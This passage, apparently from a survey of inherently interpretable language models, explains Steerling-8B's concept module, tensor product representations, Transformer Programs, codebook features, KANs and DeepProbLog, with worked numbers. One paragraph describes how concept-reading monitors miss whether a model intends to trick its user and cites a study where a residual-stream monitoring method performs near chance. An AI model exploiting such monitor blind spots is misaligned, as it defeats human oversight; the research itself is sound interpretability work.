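Guide Labs' Steerling-8B has the same additive form, but with named concepts and at a much larger scale. Guide Labs published *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* in June 2026, and Madsen, Ismail and colleagues released a revised version in August. This 8-billion-parameter diffusion language model learns to fill in masked tokens and writes text in blocks of 64 tokens.

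To make a list of concepts, Guide Labs had a language model tag 44 million short passages, which gave about 14 million distinct tags. Clustering and merging reduced these to a library of concepts such as "Mediterranean cuisine" and "gradient descent optimization". *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact number as 33,732. Another model then labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with these concepts. Steerling-8B also learns 101,196 "unknown" concepts without labels, three times the number in the library.

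The concept module sits between the last transformer layer and the output. It splits the final hidden state h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

k̂ = k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + … (known concepts)

û = u₁U₁ + u₂U₂ + … (unknown concepts)

ε = h − k̂ − û (the remainder)

Each K or U is a learned vector for one concept, and each k or u is a strength between 0 and 1 that a small network computes from h. The score (or logit) of a possible token y is the product of h with that token's output vector W, so it splits in the same way:

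score of y = k̂ · W + û · W + ε · W

Take a hidden state with only two dimensions, h = (2, 1), and let the output vector for "oven" be (1, 1).

| Part | Vector | Contribution to "oven" |
|---|---|---|
| Known concept "cooking": 0.9 × (2, 0) | (1.8, 0) | 1.8 |
| One unknown concept: 0.5 × (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Remainder | (0.2, 0.5) | 0.7 |
| Total | (2, 1) | 3.0 |

If we switch off "cooking" and leave the other parts alone, the score for "oven" falls by exactly 1.8. This is the "faithful concept attribution" that Madsen and colleagues advertise, and it involves no approximation.

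The sum would still be exact with the wrong concepts. Suppose we replace "cooking" with a "chess" vector of (0, 1), also at strength 0.9. The chess concept contributes 0.9 to "oven", the unknown concept still contributes 0.5, and the remainder becomes (2, −0.4), which contributes 1.6, so the total is again 3.0. The remainder is whatever is left over, so the three parts add up to h for any concept vectors, including random ones, and whether the concepts mean anything depends entirely on training.

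### Training the concepts

Madsen and colleagues train the model to minimize a weighted sum of four losses:

- The language loss measures how well the model fills in masked tokens.
- The concept loss compares the known concepts' strengths with the labels.
- The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between û and the part of h that the correctly labelled known concepts leave over. It pushes the remainder towards zero.
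- The independence loss measures how strongly k̂ and û vary together across tokens, so that the unknown concepts don't duplicate the known ones.

The labels apply to whole passages, so they show that "cooking" occurs somewhere in a passage but not at which token. The concept loss therefore uses the probability that the concept appears at least once, which is 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…, where kᵢ is the concept's strength at the i-th masked token. For three masked tokens with strengths 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, this is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64.

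Two more measures discourage the model from bypassing the concepts. Training randomly drops the remainder, 10 percent of the time at first and 30 percent later. It also replaces the model's predictions of the known concepts with their labels, always at the start and half of the time later. This replacement resembles Koh and colleagues' independent training and is meant to prevent leakage. But the model has to work without labels in use, so a second stage of training on 150 billion tokens phases the replacement out. After that, nothing prevents training on the language loss from adding extra information to the named concepts.

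### The four metrics

Madsen and colleagues score the result on four metrics. Two of them are the concept loss and the independence loss on new text. The third, concept contribution, is the share of a token's score that comes from the concepts, ignoring signs:

contribution = (|k̂ · W| + |û · W|) / (|k̂ · W| + |û · W| + |ε · W|)

For "oven" it is 2.3 / 3.0, or 0.77. For the fourth, alignment, a language model rates from 1 to 5 how well the tokens that a known concept's vector promotes most fit the concept's name.

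| Metric | After pretraining | After second stage | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Alignment (higher is better) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The low concept loss is only weak evidence that the model predicts concepts well, because it averages over all 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given passage. If a typical passage had 12 concepts, a model that gave every concept the same tiny probability regardless of the text would have a loss of about 0.003.

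The independence loss detects only linear relationships. Mahinpei and colleagues found that concept values can be uncorrelated and still carry information about one another, so a low score would not rule out overlap. Alignment is the most encouraging of the four, because no loss trains the model for it directly. If a vector named "cooking" promotes cooking words, that is some evidence the name is right, but it doesn't show that the concept is active only when the text is about cooking.

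None of the four tests for leakage in the way that shuffled labels do.

### Cost and size

To find out how much the concept module hurts performance, Madsen and colleagues trained many small diffusion models and ordinary next-token models, with and without the module. Training compute varied by a factor of about a thousand. All four metrics improved with compute on both types of model. Model size mattered most for the concept and independence losses, and the amount of text mattered most for alignment.

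The language loss also improved at least as fast with the module as without it. Madsen and colleagues conclude that interpretability adds "a small, fixed" offset that doesn't grow with scale. But they suspect that the curves overstate how quickly the models with concepts improve with size. The concept library is the same size in every model, so it takes up 89 percent of the parameters in the smallest and 4 percent in Steerling-8B, and the smallest models do badly as a result. The results are good evidence against a penalty that grows with size, but they don't establish how large the penalty is at 8 billion parameters, because the comparison at that size is with other developers' models.

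Predictions from the small models were close for three of the metrics. A curve based on compute alone predicted a contribution of 0.915 for Steerling-8B, and the actual value was 0.876. The independence loss was harder to predict. The same kind of curve predicted 2.16 and the actual value was 1.55, which Madsen and colleagues describe as better than expected. But their more detailed fit, which treats model size and amount of text separately, predicted 0.62, and by that standard the result was much worse than expected.

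| Model | Training compute (Steerling-8B = 1) | Average on 7 tests | Average on 6 tests after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 | not reported |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 55.4 |

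Guide Labs describes Steerling-8B as within about 10 percent of these models on average and ahead of those with comparable compute budgets. The first claim is roughly right for the base model, but the second ignores LLaDA, a diffusion model like Steerling-8B that used about as much compute as LLaMA2 and DeepSeek and scored ten points higher. After instruction tuning, the gap to LLaDA is 21 points. The comparison models are also old, dating from 2023 to early 2025. Steerling-8B shows that a model with a concept module can be a reasonable small language model, but nobody has tried the design in a model near the current frontier.

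### Entangled heads and unresponsive concepts

Madsen and colleagues report that the independence loss rose sharply in the last third of pretraining and peaked at about 2.7, which meant that the known and unknown concepts had begun to carry overlapping information. By then the training schedule was masking most of each text and supplying correct labels less often. The problem had not appeared in small test runs. The second stage, with lighter masking and a revised loss, reduced the independence loss to 1.546, but instruction tuning raised it to 2.863, above its earlier peak. Madsen and colleagues say the cause is unclear.

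The other problem was steering, which means changing a concept's strength to change what the model writes. For each of 72 randomly chosen concepts, they added the concept's vector to the hidden state in several layers and had a language model rate the resulting text, from 0 to 2, for how strongly it expressed the concept and how well it read.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined (harmonic mean) |
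|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, after pretraining | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt, after pretraining | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering, after pretraining | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, after second stage | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

After pretraining, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered the model toward them. The model had not been trained with injected concept vectors, so the second stage included four short phases that taught it to respond to them, using text with concept labels on individual tokens. Every steering score improved, but the combined score only matched what a plain prompt had achieved earlier.

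The model needs this extra training even though its concepts have exact effects, because the formula only covers changes made in the concept module, after the last transformer layer. Steering adds a vector earlier, and the remaining layers transform it in ways the formula doesn't describe.

Even subtracting a concept at the last step has side effects. A concept vector raises the scores of some tokens and lowers those of others, so subtracting it raises the scores it had lowered. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted a concept for academic and commercial publishing, words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. They solved this by applying the subtraction only to the tokens that the concept promotes.

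### An outside test

Basu and colleagues tested whether doctors could use the concepts to fix mistakes. They gave 400 patient cases, 144 of them urgent, to the version of Steerling-8B available in March 2026 and checked its answers for words such as "emergency". The model identified 51 of the 144 urgent cases. For the 132 urgent cases that a physician had written, the researchers then changed the 20 known concepts most associated with each type of hazard.

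| Change to the concepts | Missed hazards corrected (of 85) | Correct detections lost (of 47) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts switched off | 17 | 25 |
| Hazard concepts raised to a high but normal level | 19 | 24 |
| Random concepts switched off | 26 | 29 |

Turning the hazard concepts up had almost the same effect as turning them off, and editing random concepts did no worse. The edits seem to have disrupted the model enough to change its answers without making it more sensitive to hazards.

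This result covers only one task, and Steerling-8B was bad at it to begin with. The concept library is general, though Basu and colleagues describe it as medical, so it may have had few concepts that suited these cases. The result doesn't contradict the formula, which only gives how much a change to a concept moves each token's score. But a doctor wants to know whether the model will detect an emergency, and the concept names didn't help predict that.

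### Taking away the remainder

The model would not need the remainder if the named and unknown concepts were sufficient. Madsen and colleagues tested a one-billion-parameter version without it. Concept contribution in that version was 1.0 by construction, because nothing else could contribute. But the model was also less capable, and they considered the loss large enough to keep the remainder in Steerling-8B.

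This is the most informative experiment in the report, because it shows that a perfect contribution score is easy to reach but keeping it has serious drawbacks. It also suggests that the remainder matters more than its share of the score implies. In Steerling-8B that share is about 12 percent, but a model picks tokens by comparing their scores, so a small part can decide a close comparison. Suppose "oven" gets 8 points from the concepts and 1 from the remainder, while "stove" gets 8.5 and 0. The model picks "oven" only because of the remainder, even though the concept contribution for "oven" is 0.89.

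Ignoring signs can make the metric misleading in another way. If the known concepts add 5 points to a token's score and the unknown concepts subtract 5, they cancel, and a remainder that adds 1 point accounts for the whole net score. The contribution metric is still 10/11, or 0.91.

### Concepts without names

The contribution metric also counts the unknown concepts as explained, so a score of 0.876 doesn't show whether the 33,732 named concepts account for most of that score or very little of it.

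Some unknown concepts are easy to name after training. The essay *Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo, 2024, updated March 2026) lists British spelling, broken Unicode characters, and the word "you" in six languages. But naming them is the same post-hoc work that researchers do with sparse autoencoders, and it has the same weakness. The reconstruction and independence losses depend only on the total, û, so they do not favour one way of dividing it into 101,196 concepts over another. A different training run could therefore produce a different set, as with other factors learned without labels.

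The module gives every concept its own vector, which Madsen and colleagues say "sidesteps superposition by construction". But the hidden state has far fewer dimensions than the model has concepts, so the vectors must overlap. After the second stage, the module uses only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest unknown ones for each token. This makes each explanation much shorter, but up to four-fifths of the concepts in it may have no label from training.

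### Above the transformer

Even if the remainder were zero and every concept had a good name, the explanation would begin at the last hidden state. The concept module contains about 4 percent of Steerling-8B's parameters. Nearly all of the rest are in an ordinary transformer, which computes how strongly each concept is present, and the module does not explain that computation.

The two reversible loan models had the same problem. If a concept called "reliable borrower" contributes most of the score for "approve", the formula doesn't show whether the transformer inferred that concept from the applicant's income or their postcode.

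Steerling-8B has a separate tool for tracing an output to the input. It estimates each token's influence by gradually replacing it with the mask that the model learned to treat as missing information. The mask is a sensible baseline because the model saw masked text throughout training. The tool could show that the postcode mattered, but not what the layers in between did with it. A third tool finds training passages that resemble the output, though Madsen and colleagues say clearly that resemblance does not show that those passages caused it.

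### Five conditions

Madsen and colleagues set out five conditions that a model must meet to be "inherently interpretable":

1. Nativeness: the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
2. Agreement: the explanation predicts how much an intervention will change a token's score, to within a stated tolerance, before anyone carries it out.
3. Validity: the intervention is of a kind that the model met in training.
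4. Interpretation: each variable's description accurately says what the variable encodes.
5. Coverage: the variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest.

The first three conditions concern cause and effect, and the last two concern meaning. Leakage breaks only the fourth condition. If a variable named "sports" also encodes a person's gender, the formula will still correctly predict the effect of changing it, but the variable's description is incomplete.

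Steerling-8B meets the first two conditions exactly for changes inside the concept module. For steering, it met the third only after extra training. The fourth is the least certain because average alignment was 3.77 out of 5 and there was no direct test for leakage. Its coverage of 87.6 percent meets the fifth condition if the required share is 80 percent, but not if it is 90 percent. Because unknown concepts count towards coverage, a model could meet the fifth condition mostly with variables that nobody has described, and those variables would fail the fourth.

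A model can satisfy all five conditions and still contain a transformer that nobody understands, because the conditions apply only to particular questions about particular variables. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that they "do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable". In the March essay, Adebayo, who runs Guide Labs and supervised the project, called Steerling-8B "fully transparent by design". By June, Guide Labs described it as "not a fully transparent model". The later description is much more accurate, because the readable part of the network is its last step.

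## Symbols stored in vectors and networks converted to programs

A sum of concept vectors, like the one in Steerling-8B, doesn't record how the concepts are arranged. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same words, so adding up one vector per word gives both sentences the same hidden state. Logic and program code can represent arrangement, and researchers have tried to give neural networks this ability in two ways. One stores symbols and their positions in vectors by a fixed rule, so anyone who knows the rule can read them back. The other restricts a network so tightly that its weights can be translated into a program.

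### Binding a word to its role

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky introduced tensor product representations in 1987 and published a longer account in 1990. These representations treat a structure as a set of roles, such as subject and object, and fillers, such as "cats" and "dogs". Every role and every filler has its own vector. To bind a filler f to a role r, we multiply each number in f by each number in r, which gives a grid of numbers written f ⊗ r. The whole structure is the sum of these grids:

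T = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

Leaving the verb aside for now, let "cats" be the vector (2, 1) and "dogs" be (1, 3). Let the subject role be (0.6, 0.8) and the object role be (0.8, −0.6).

| | Cats as subject | Dogs as object | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 1.2, 1.6 | 0.8, −0.6 | 2, 1 |
| Second row | 0.6, 0.8 | 2.4, −1.8 | 3, −1 |

Every number in the sum depends on both words. Multiplying each row by the subject role recovers the subject: 2×0.6 + 1×0.8 = 2 and 3×0.6 − 1×0.8 = 1, which is "cats". The object role gives 2×0.8 − 1×0.6 = 1 and 3×0.8 + 1×0.6 = 3, which is "dogs". This step, called unbinding, is exact because the two roles are perpendicular and have length 1, so the other word cancels out. "Dogs chase cats" gives the rows (2.2, −0.4) and (2.6, 1.8), so the two sentences now have different representations.

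Unbinding can work even when the roles aren't perpendicular. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes using a separate unbinding vector for each role, whose dot product is 1 with that role and 0 with every other role. For the roles (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the unbinding vector for the first is (1, −0.75). Such vectors exist as long as no role is a weighted sum of the others.

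### More roles than dimensions

With only two dimensions, a third role has to be a weighted sum of the first two. Suppose the verb's role is (1, 0) and "chase" is (5, 0). Adding this pair changes the rows of T to (7, 1) and (3, −1).

| Role | Correct filler | What unbinding gives | Nearest word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | cats (2, 1) | (5, 1) | chase |
| Verb | chase (5, 0) | (7, 3) | chase |
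| Object | dogs (1, 3) | (5, 3) | chase |

The subject now reads as "cats" plus 0.6 times "chase", because the product of the subject and verb roles is 0.6. This interference, called crosstalk, turns the sentence into "chase chase chase". No other choice of read-out vectors would fix all three roles, because the grid holds four numbers and the three fillers have six in total.

In high dimensions the problem is milder, because random directions are nearly perpendicular. The dot product of two random roles of length 1 in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d, with a random sign. Reading one of n stored fillers brings in n − 1 of these errors. Their squares add up, so if the fillers are equally long, the noise is about √((n − 1)/d) times the length of a filler. In 1,000 dimensions, the noise is 10 percent of a filler's length for 11 pairs, 32 percent for 101, and 100 percent for 1,001. Superposition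 also depends on nearly perpendicular directions.

The cost is size. If roles and fillers each have 1,000 dimensions, the grid has a million numbers, and binding the result to another role multiplies that by 1,000 again. Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, kept the width fixed by using circular convolution instead:

zₖ = Σⱼ fⱼ rₖ₋ⱼ

The positions wrap around at the end of the vector. If r is (0, 1, 0), convolution shifts the filler by one place, so (1, 2, 3) becomes (3, 1, 2), and shifting back recovers it. Convolution with an ordinary role produces a weighted mixture of all possible shifts of the filler, and the usual way of undoing this recovers the filler only approximately.

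With random vectors of length about 1, every stored pair adds noise roughly as long as the filler itself. The noise points in a random direction, so after n pairs in d dimensions its overlap with any particular filler is typically about √(n/d), while the correct filler's overlap is about 1. Plate therefore used a separate clean-up memory, which compares the noisy result with every known filler and returns the closest. In 1,000 dimensions, 10 pairs give a noise overlap of about 0.1, and the correct filler stands out. With 100 pairs the noise overlap is about 0.32, and out of 10,000 candidates several wrong fillers would score above 1 by chance.

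### Whether trained networks use such codes

Nobody builds standard networks this way, but training might lead them to something similar. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, tested recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. The networks had learned to compress up to six digits into one vector and reproduce the digits from it. The researchers guessed a set of roles, trained a tensor product to imitate each network's vectors, and fed the imitations to that network's decoder.

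For an ordinary left-to-right network, the decoder still reproduced over 99 percent of the sequences when the roles counted positions from both ends. That fell to 87 percent when they counted only from the left, and to 11 percent when they counted only from the right. For sentence encoders, giving every word the same role, which ignores order, worked almost as well as any structured scheme on most tests. Those networks seem to have stored mainly which words a sentence contained, perhaps because their training rarely required more.

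In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) extended the test to transformers and large language models. Their most thorough experiment used OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. At every layer, they replaced the hidden state of every input token outside the fixed template text with one computed from a tensor product formula. With roles designed for each task, such as "adjective describing the object", the model's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original.

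They also edited single bindings. Starting from "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted "polite" as object adjective and added it as subject adjective, and the model answered as if the economists were polite. Across 31 types of edit, the intended change happened 90.3 percent of the time on average. In five of the six tasks, the formula also worked well for word-role combinations missing from its own training data, which suggests that the model combines words and roles systematically.

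This is good evidence because the formula can fail. The wrong roles gave poor results, whereas the unrestricted nonlinear maps that Sutter and colleagues studied could match almost anything. But the researchers had to supply the roles, for narrow tasks whose structure they already knew, and one model took over 3,000 GPU hours. Holographic codes are a special case of the formula they used, so the test can't show which kind of binding a network has. McCoy and colleagues also don't explain how the layers produce and use the vectors, only how the vectors are organized. *Attention as Binding* (2025) suggests that attention keys could act as roles and the values they retrieve as fillers, with little crosstalk if the keys are nearly perpendicular.

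Even this structure is approximate. In one test, a separate decoder had learned to reconstruct complex sentences from GPT-OSS's hidden state at the final period. It reconstructed 71 percent of sentences exactly from the real hidden states and 96 percent from the tensor product imitations, which it had never trained on. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model holds a noisy version of the symbolic code and that the tensor product formula removes noise.

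A tool that reads only concepts will miss these bindings. It would list the same concepts whether the model means to trick its user or the user means to trick the model, though only the first is a cause for concern. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, studied a proposed method of monitoring models by translating a small part of the residual stream into words. In three models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, probes on the whole residual stream identified who did what to whom almost perfectly. Probes on the part that translates into words performed close to chance and worse than probes on a random subspace of the same size.

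### Programs compiled into transformers

If a network's vectors can hold symbols, its layers might carry out the steps of a program. RASP, a programming language that Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021, contains only operations that a transformer can perform. Its "select" operation uses a yes-or-no rule to mark which positions should attend to which others, and "aggregate" collects values from the marked positions. Other operations work on each position separately, as an MLP does.

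Reversing a string takes three steps. Suppose a start marker is at position 0, the letters c, a, b are at positions 1 to 3, and an end marker is at position 4.

1. Every position looks up where the end marker is (4).
2. Every position subtracts its own number from that, giving the letters 3, 2 and 1.
3. Every position copies the letter at the resulting position, giving b, a, c.

Tracr, a compiler from 2023, turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Every part of the resulting network has a known purpose, so researchers can use these networks to test interpretability tools. But a person has to write the program first. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) go in the opposite direction, from network to program. They point out that there is no clear way to translate an arbitrary trained transformer into RASP, so they design a restricted transformer that can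 learn from data and still be translated.

### A transformer that prints as code

In a Transformer Program, the residual stream is a list of separate variables, each with a fixed set of possible values. A layer can append new variables but can't change existing ones. Each attention head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. It matches each query value to exactly one key value and copies the value variable from the nearest matching position. Some heads can also count matching positions. An MLP is a lookup table with two input variables, so if each variable has k possible values, the table has k² entries.

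Gradient descent can't adjust an all-or-nothing choice, so training starts with mixtures. A head might read 60 percent of one variable and 40 percent of another. Lowering a "temperature" setting during training pushes each mixture towards a single option. After training, software selects the most likely option for every choice and converts the resulting discrete network into Python code that behaves identically.

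Friedman and colleagues' simplest example has two layers with one attention head each. The input alternates letters and numbers and ends with a letter. The program must output the number that followed that final letter earlier in the input, or "unknown" if the letter is new. For "a1b2a", the answer is 1.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a | 1 | b | 2 | a |
| Head 1: copy the previous token | start | a | 1 | b | 2 |

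At position 5 the current token is "a". The second head matches it to position 2, where the first head stored "a", and copies the token there, which is 1. At position 3 the letter "b" is new, so the second head finds no match and defaults to the start marker, and the program outputs "unknown". The learned program was correct on every test example.

The printed code expresses "the previous token" only as a list of cases. If the query is at position 2, the key must be at position 1; if the query is at position 3, the key must be at position 2; and so on. At position 9, the last one, the key must be at position 0 instead of 8. This looks like a bug but is harmless, because no later position uses the result. Even in a two-head program, a reader has to work out which lines matter and what they do together.

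### Accuracy and length

Friedman and colleagues trained programs on seven tasks from the original RASP work. The inputs had at most 8 tokens, or 16 for the bracket tasks. The line counts below are for the best program on each task, before and after software removed redundant code.

| Task | Tokens correct (%) | Lines | Lines after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count how often each token occurs | 100.0 | 324 | 160 |
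| Count tokens that are equally frequent | 98.4 | 1,309 | 423 |
| Reverse the input | 99.8 | 1,893 | 713 |
| Sort the input | 99.8 | 1,503 | 635 |
| Rank tokens by frequency | 75.7 | 1,880 | 666 |
| Check brackets of one type | 99.3 | 9,975 | 892 |
| Check brackets of two types | 99.1 | 5,406 | 733 |

The program for reversing eight tokens is 713 lines long, including some library functions, while the handwritten method takes three steps and works on sequences of any length. The learned sorting programs rely partly on rules of thumb. For positions near the start of the output, one attention head looks for a 1, and for later positions it looks for a 4. It then raises the score of whatever it finds.

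Ordinary transformers did better than Transformer Programs on most of the tasks. When the researchers raised the maximum length and vocabulary size from 8 to 16, both kinds of model got worse, but in the hardest setting the Transformer Program fell more than 50 points behind. On named entity recognition (labelling the people, places and organizations in news text), the program scored 76.1 and an ordinary transformer scored 70.5. The program also came within three points of the ordinary transformer on four text classification tests. These comparisons are weak because the ordinary transformers were small, and on three of the four classification tests, counting words came within about two points of the best transformer.

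The trouble seems to lie more in training than in the restrictions. A network trained from random weights to reverse 16 tokens reached about 24 percent accuracy. When the researchers set the attention rules and the choice of variables by hand, the network learned the rest and reached 99.9 percent in two runs out of three. When they left one more part to training, the second head's matching rule, accuracy fell to between 19 and 40 percent.

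### Checking a program on every input

Accuracy per token is also a lenient measure, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained 2,160 Transformer Programs and scored whole answers. Their best frequency-ranking program got 82.9 percent of tokens right but only 16.5 percent of whole answers. For adding one- or two-digit numbers, the figures were 75.1 and 2.7 percent.

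Accuracy can drop sharply when the mixtures turn into single choices. Partway through training, one addition network got 90.5 percent of whole answers right while its choices were still mixed, but the program extracted from it then got 14.2 percent right. Lee and colleagues also tried improvements to the training method that other researchers had published in 2025, but accuracy stayed below that of their comparison models.

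In the counting task, readable code helped explain and fix an error that the test set had missed. One program scored 100 percent on its test set, but a solver that searches for counterexamples found that it failed on seven copies of the number 4. The code showed that the program counted the seven copies correctly, but its list of possible answers stopped at six because no training example had needed a seven. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and retrained the network from five random seeds. All five networks then gave the right answer for all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven values. The method doesn't extend far, however. On a related task, the solver took about 100 minutes for inputs of length seven and didn't finish within eight hours for length eight.

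Frequency ranking was harder to understand. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the program should output 4, 3, 1, but it gave 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the error in the second position to a component that correctly counts four 4s. The last step multiplies this count by a learned weight for each possible answer.

| Contribution to the second output | Score for 3 | Score for 4 |
|---|---|---|
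| Everything else | 15.9 | 15.8 |
| The count of 4s | −8.6 | −1.4 |
| Total | 7.3 | 14.4 |

This fully accounts for the final step of one mistake on one input. The program has over 2,000 lines and 96 attention and MLP components, and Lee and colleagues say they did not recover its ranking algorithm. A retrained version made a different mistake on the same input. Their own handwritten solution is also long, because it ranks with a lookup table that grows roughly as N^V, where N is the input length and V the number of symbols. The table has about 262,000 entries for 8 tokens and 6 symbols, and about 2 × 10¹⁹ for 16 tokens and 16 symbols.

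### Fitting formulas to small modules

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) aimed for shorter programs. Their Discrete Transformer stores single numbers instead of categories. Each attention head can only copy a number from one position, and each small MLP usually takes just two numbers as input. After training, software checks whether a head follows a simple pattern, such as "one step back" or "the largest of the last few". It then uses symbolic regression, an automated search through formulas, to find one that fits each MLP.

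One task was to report whether the last two bits differ. With x for the current bit and p for the previous one, the extracted code amounts to:

m = 3.57(p − 0.41)(x − 0.41) − 0.61

output = −0.56m + 0.17x + 0.17p

Multiplying this out and rounding gives x + p − 2xp, which is 0 when the bits are equal and 1 when they differ. The raw code is exact enough to run, but the function it computes would be hard to recognize without the algebra.

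The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. The clearest failures were dividing by three (67 percent accuracy) and simulating motion in a magnetic field (2 percent). Zhang and colleagues had left out tasks whose rules their formula search couldn't express, so the success rate applies to problems already known to have short solutions. The formulas are also fitted to the modules' behaviour, whereas the code for a Transformer Program is a direct printout of its components. The shorter code is therefore partly an approximation, which intrinsic designs are meant to avoid. Zhang and colleagues note that tasks combining information from many positions may need more layers as the input grows.

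### Discrete codes inside a language model

Another approach makes the hidden states discrete but leaves the rest of the network alone. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) adds a codebook, a long list of learned vectors called codes, to each layer of existing transformers. The network compares its current vector with every code, keeps the k most similar ones, and passes on only their sum. Each code is either on or off, so a weakly active feature can't carry information unnoticed.

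They first tested this on sequences from an artificial system with 100 states. With one code active per codebook, the network developed separate codes for individual states, even though each MLP layer had only 128 neurons. These codes identified their states with an average precision of 97.1 percent, compared with 70.5 percent for the best single neurons. Swapping one state's codes for another's made the network predict as if the system were in the other state.

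But only 63.7 percent of the transitions this network generated followed the system's rules, compared with 96.8 percent for the original network. Allowing 128 codes at a time raised the share to 95.8 percent, but a reader then has to interpret 128 codes for each vector.

The same trade-off appeared in a language model with 410 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia articles. Codebooks on the attention heads, with eight codes active in each, lowered its accuracy at predicting the next token from 50.5 to 46.7 percent, about the same as an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. With 64 codes active, accuracy was 48.4 percent. Tamkin and colleagues found codes for topics such as months and negative emotions, and could steer the text by switching codes on. Gao and colleagues point out that nobody knows how the method behaves in much larger models.

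Discrete states can still be too numerous to list. Choosing 8 codes out of 10,000 gives about 2.5 × 10²⁷ combinations. The codebook also doesn't explain the ordinary transformer weights that turn one layer's codes into the next layer's.

### Learned curves that become formulas

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, or KANs, try to make the computation itself readable. Instead of weights and a fixed function such as ReLU, a KAN has a separate learned curve for every connection and adds up the results. The design comes from a theorem that any continuous function of n variables, on a bounded range, can be built from addition and functions of one variable:

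f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Φ₁(φ₁₁(x₁) + … + φ₁ₙ(xₙ)) + Φ₂(φ₂₁(x₁) + … + φ₂ₙ(xₙ)) + …

The sum has 2n + 1 terms. The outer functions Φ are what separate this from an additive model, because they allow interactions. Multiplication, for example, needs only straight lines and parabolas:

xy = ½(x + y)² − ½(x² + y²)

For x = 3 and y = 4, the first layer computes 3 + 4 = 7 and 9 + 16 = 25. The second computes 49/2 − 25/2 = 12. If a trained KAN learned these curves, a person could plot them, recognize the parabolas and replace the network with the formula. Gao and colleagues report that this sometimes works after connections that contribute little are removed.

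However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the curves will be smooth or recognizable, and their number grows quickly with layer size. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million curves. Gao and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Hou and colleagues, which found that KANs often need much more computation than standard MLPs, train less stably, and perform worse as the model or the number of inputs grows.

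### Exact code that nobody understands

Being exact and discrete doesn't make a program readable. Every network that runs on a computer is already such a program, because the machine rounds each number to a fixed number of bits. Someone could print Llama-3.1-8B as Python with one line for every multiplication. The code would reproduce the whole network exactly, but it would be useless as an explanation.

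Transformer Programs improve on this by making each piece simple enough that a person can read any one attention rule in a few minutes. But the restrictions don't give the variables meaningful names or keep the number of rules small. In one of the bracket-checking programs, an MLP outputs the value 13. Friedman and colleagues worked out that 13 means an opening bracket followed directly by a closing bracket of the wrong type, and that a later head passes this information on. The code contains only the number, so finding its meaning takes the same kind of analysis that researchers do on ordinary networks, though with better tools, such as a standard debugger.

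Reading the pieces one at a time isn't enough either, because a piece's role can depend on the rest of the program. In the frequency-ranking programs, for example, a count can affect the answer directly and also feed into later lookup tables. Friedman and colleagues suggest treating programs for complex tasks as collections of readable features instead of single algorithms. This is reasonable, but it leaves the whole computation unexplained. A better training method might find shorter programs for tasks that have them. Whether language is one of those tasks depends on how long its shortest complete explanation would be.

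The named entity program, an example of such code for real text, sorts its vocabulary into numbered groups. One rule makes "location" more likely when the previous word belongs to group 3. That group includes "at" and "In", which make sense before a place name, but also "Saturday" and "match".

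## Neural networks joined to logical reasoning

Turning a whole network into readable code has worked only for small tasks. Neurosymbolic systems make only part of the computation readable. A neural network turns raw input, such as an image, into symbols, and a logic program written by a person derives the answer from them. People can read the program, but its explanations are true only if each symbol means what its name suggests. Training on correct answers often fails to ensure this.

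### Adding two handwritten digits

Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, extended ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts can have probabilities, so that a neural network can supply those probabilities. Their main example takes images of two handwritten digits and returns the sum. The program needs one rule:

addition(X, Y, Z) :- digit(X, X2), digit(Y, Y2), Z is X2 + Y2.

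In words, images X and Y add up to Z if X shows the digit X2, Y shows the digit Y2, and Z equals X2 + Y2. For each image, the network gives a probability to every digit from 0 to 9. The probability of a sum z is then

P(z) = Σ P(first image shows a) × P(second image shows b), over all a and b with a + b = z

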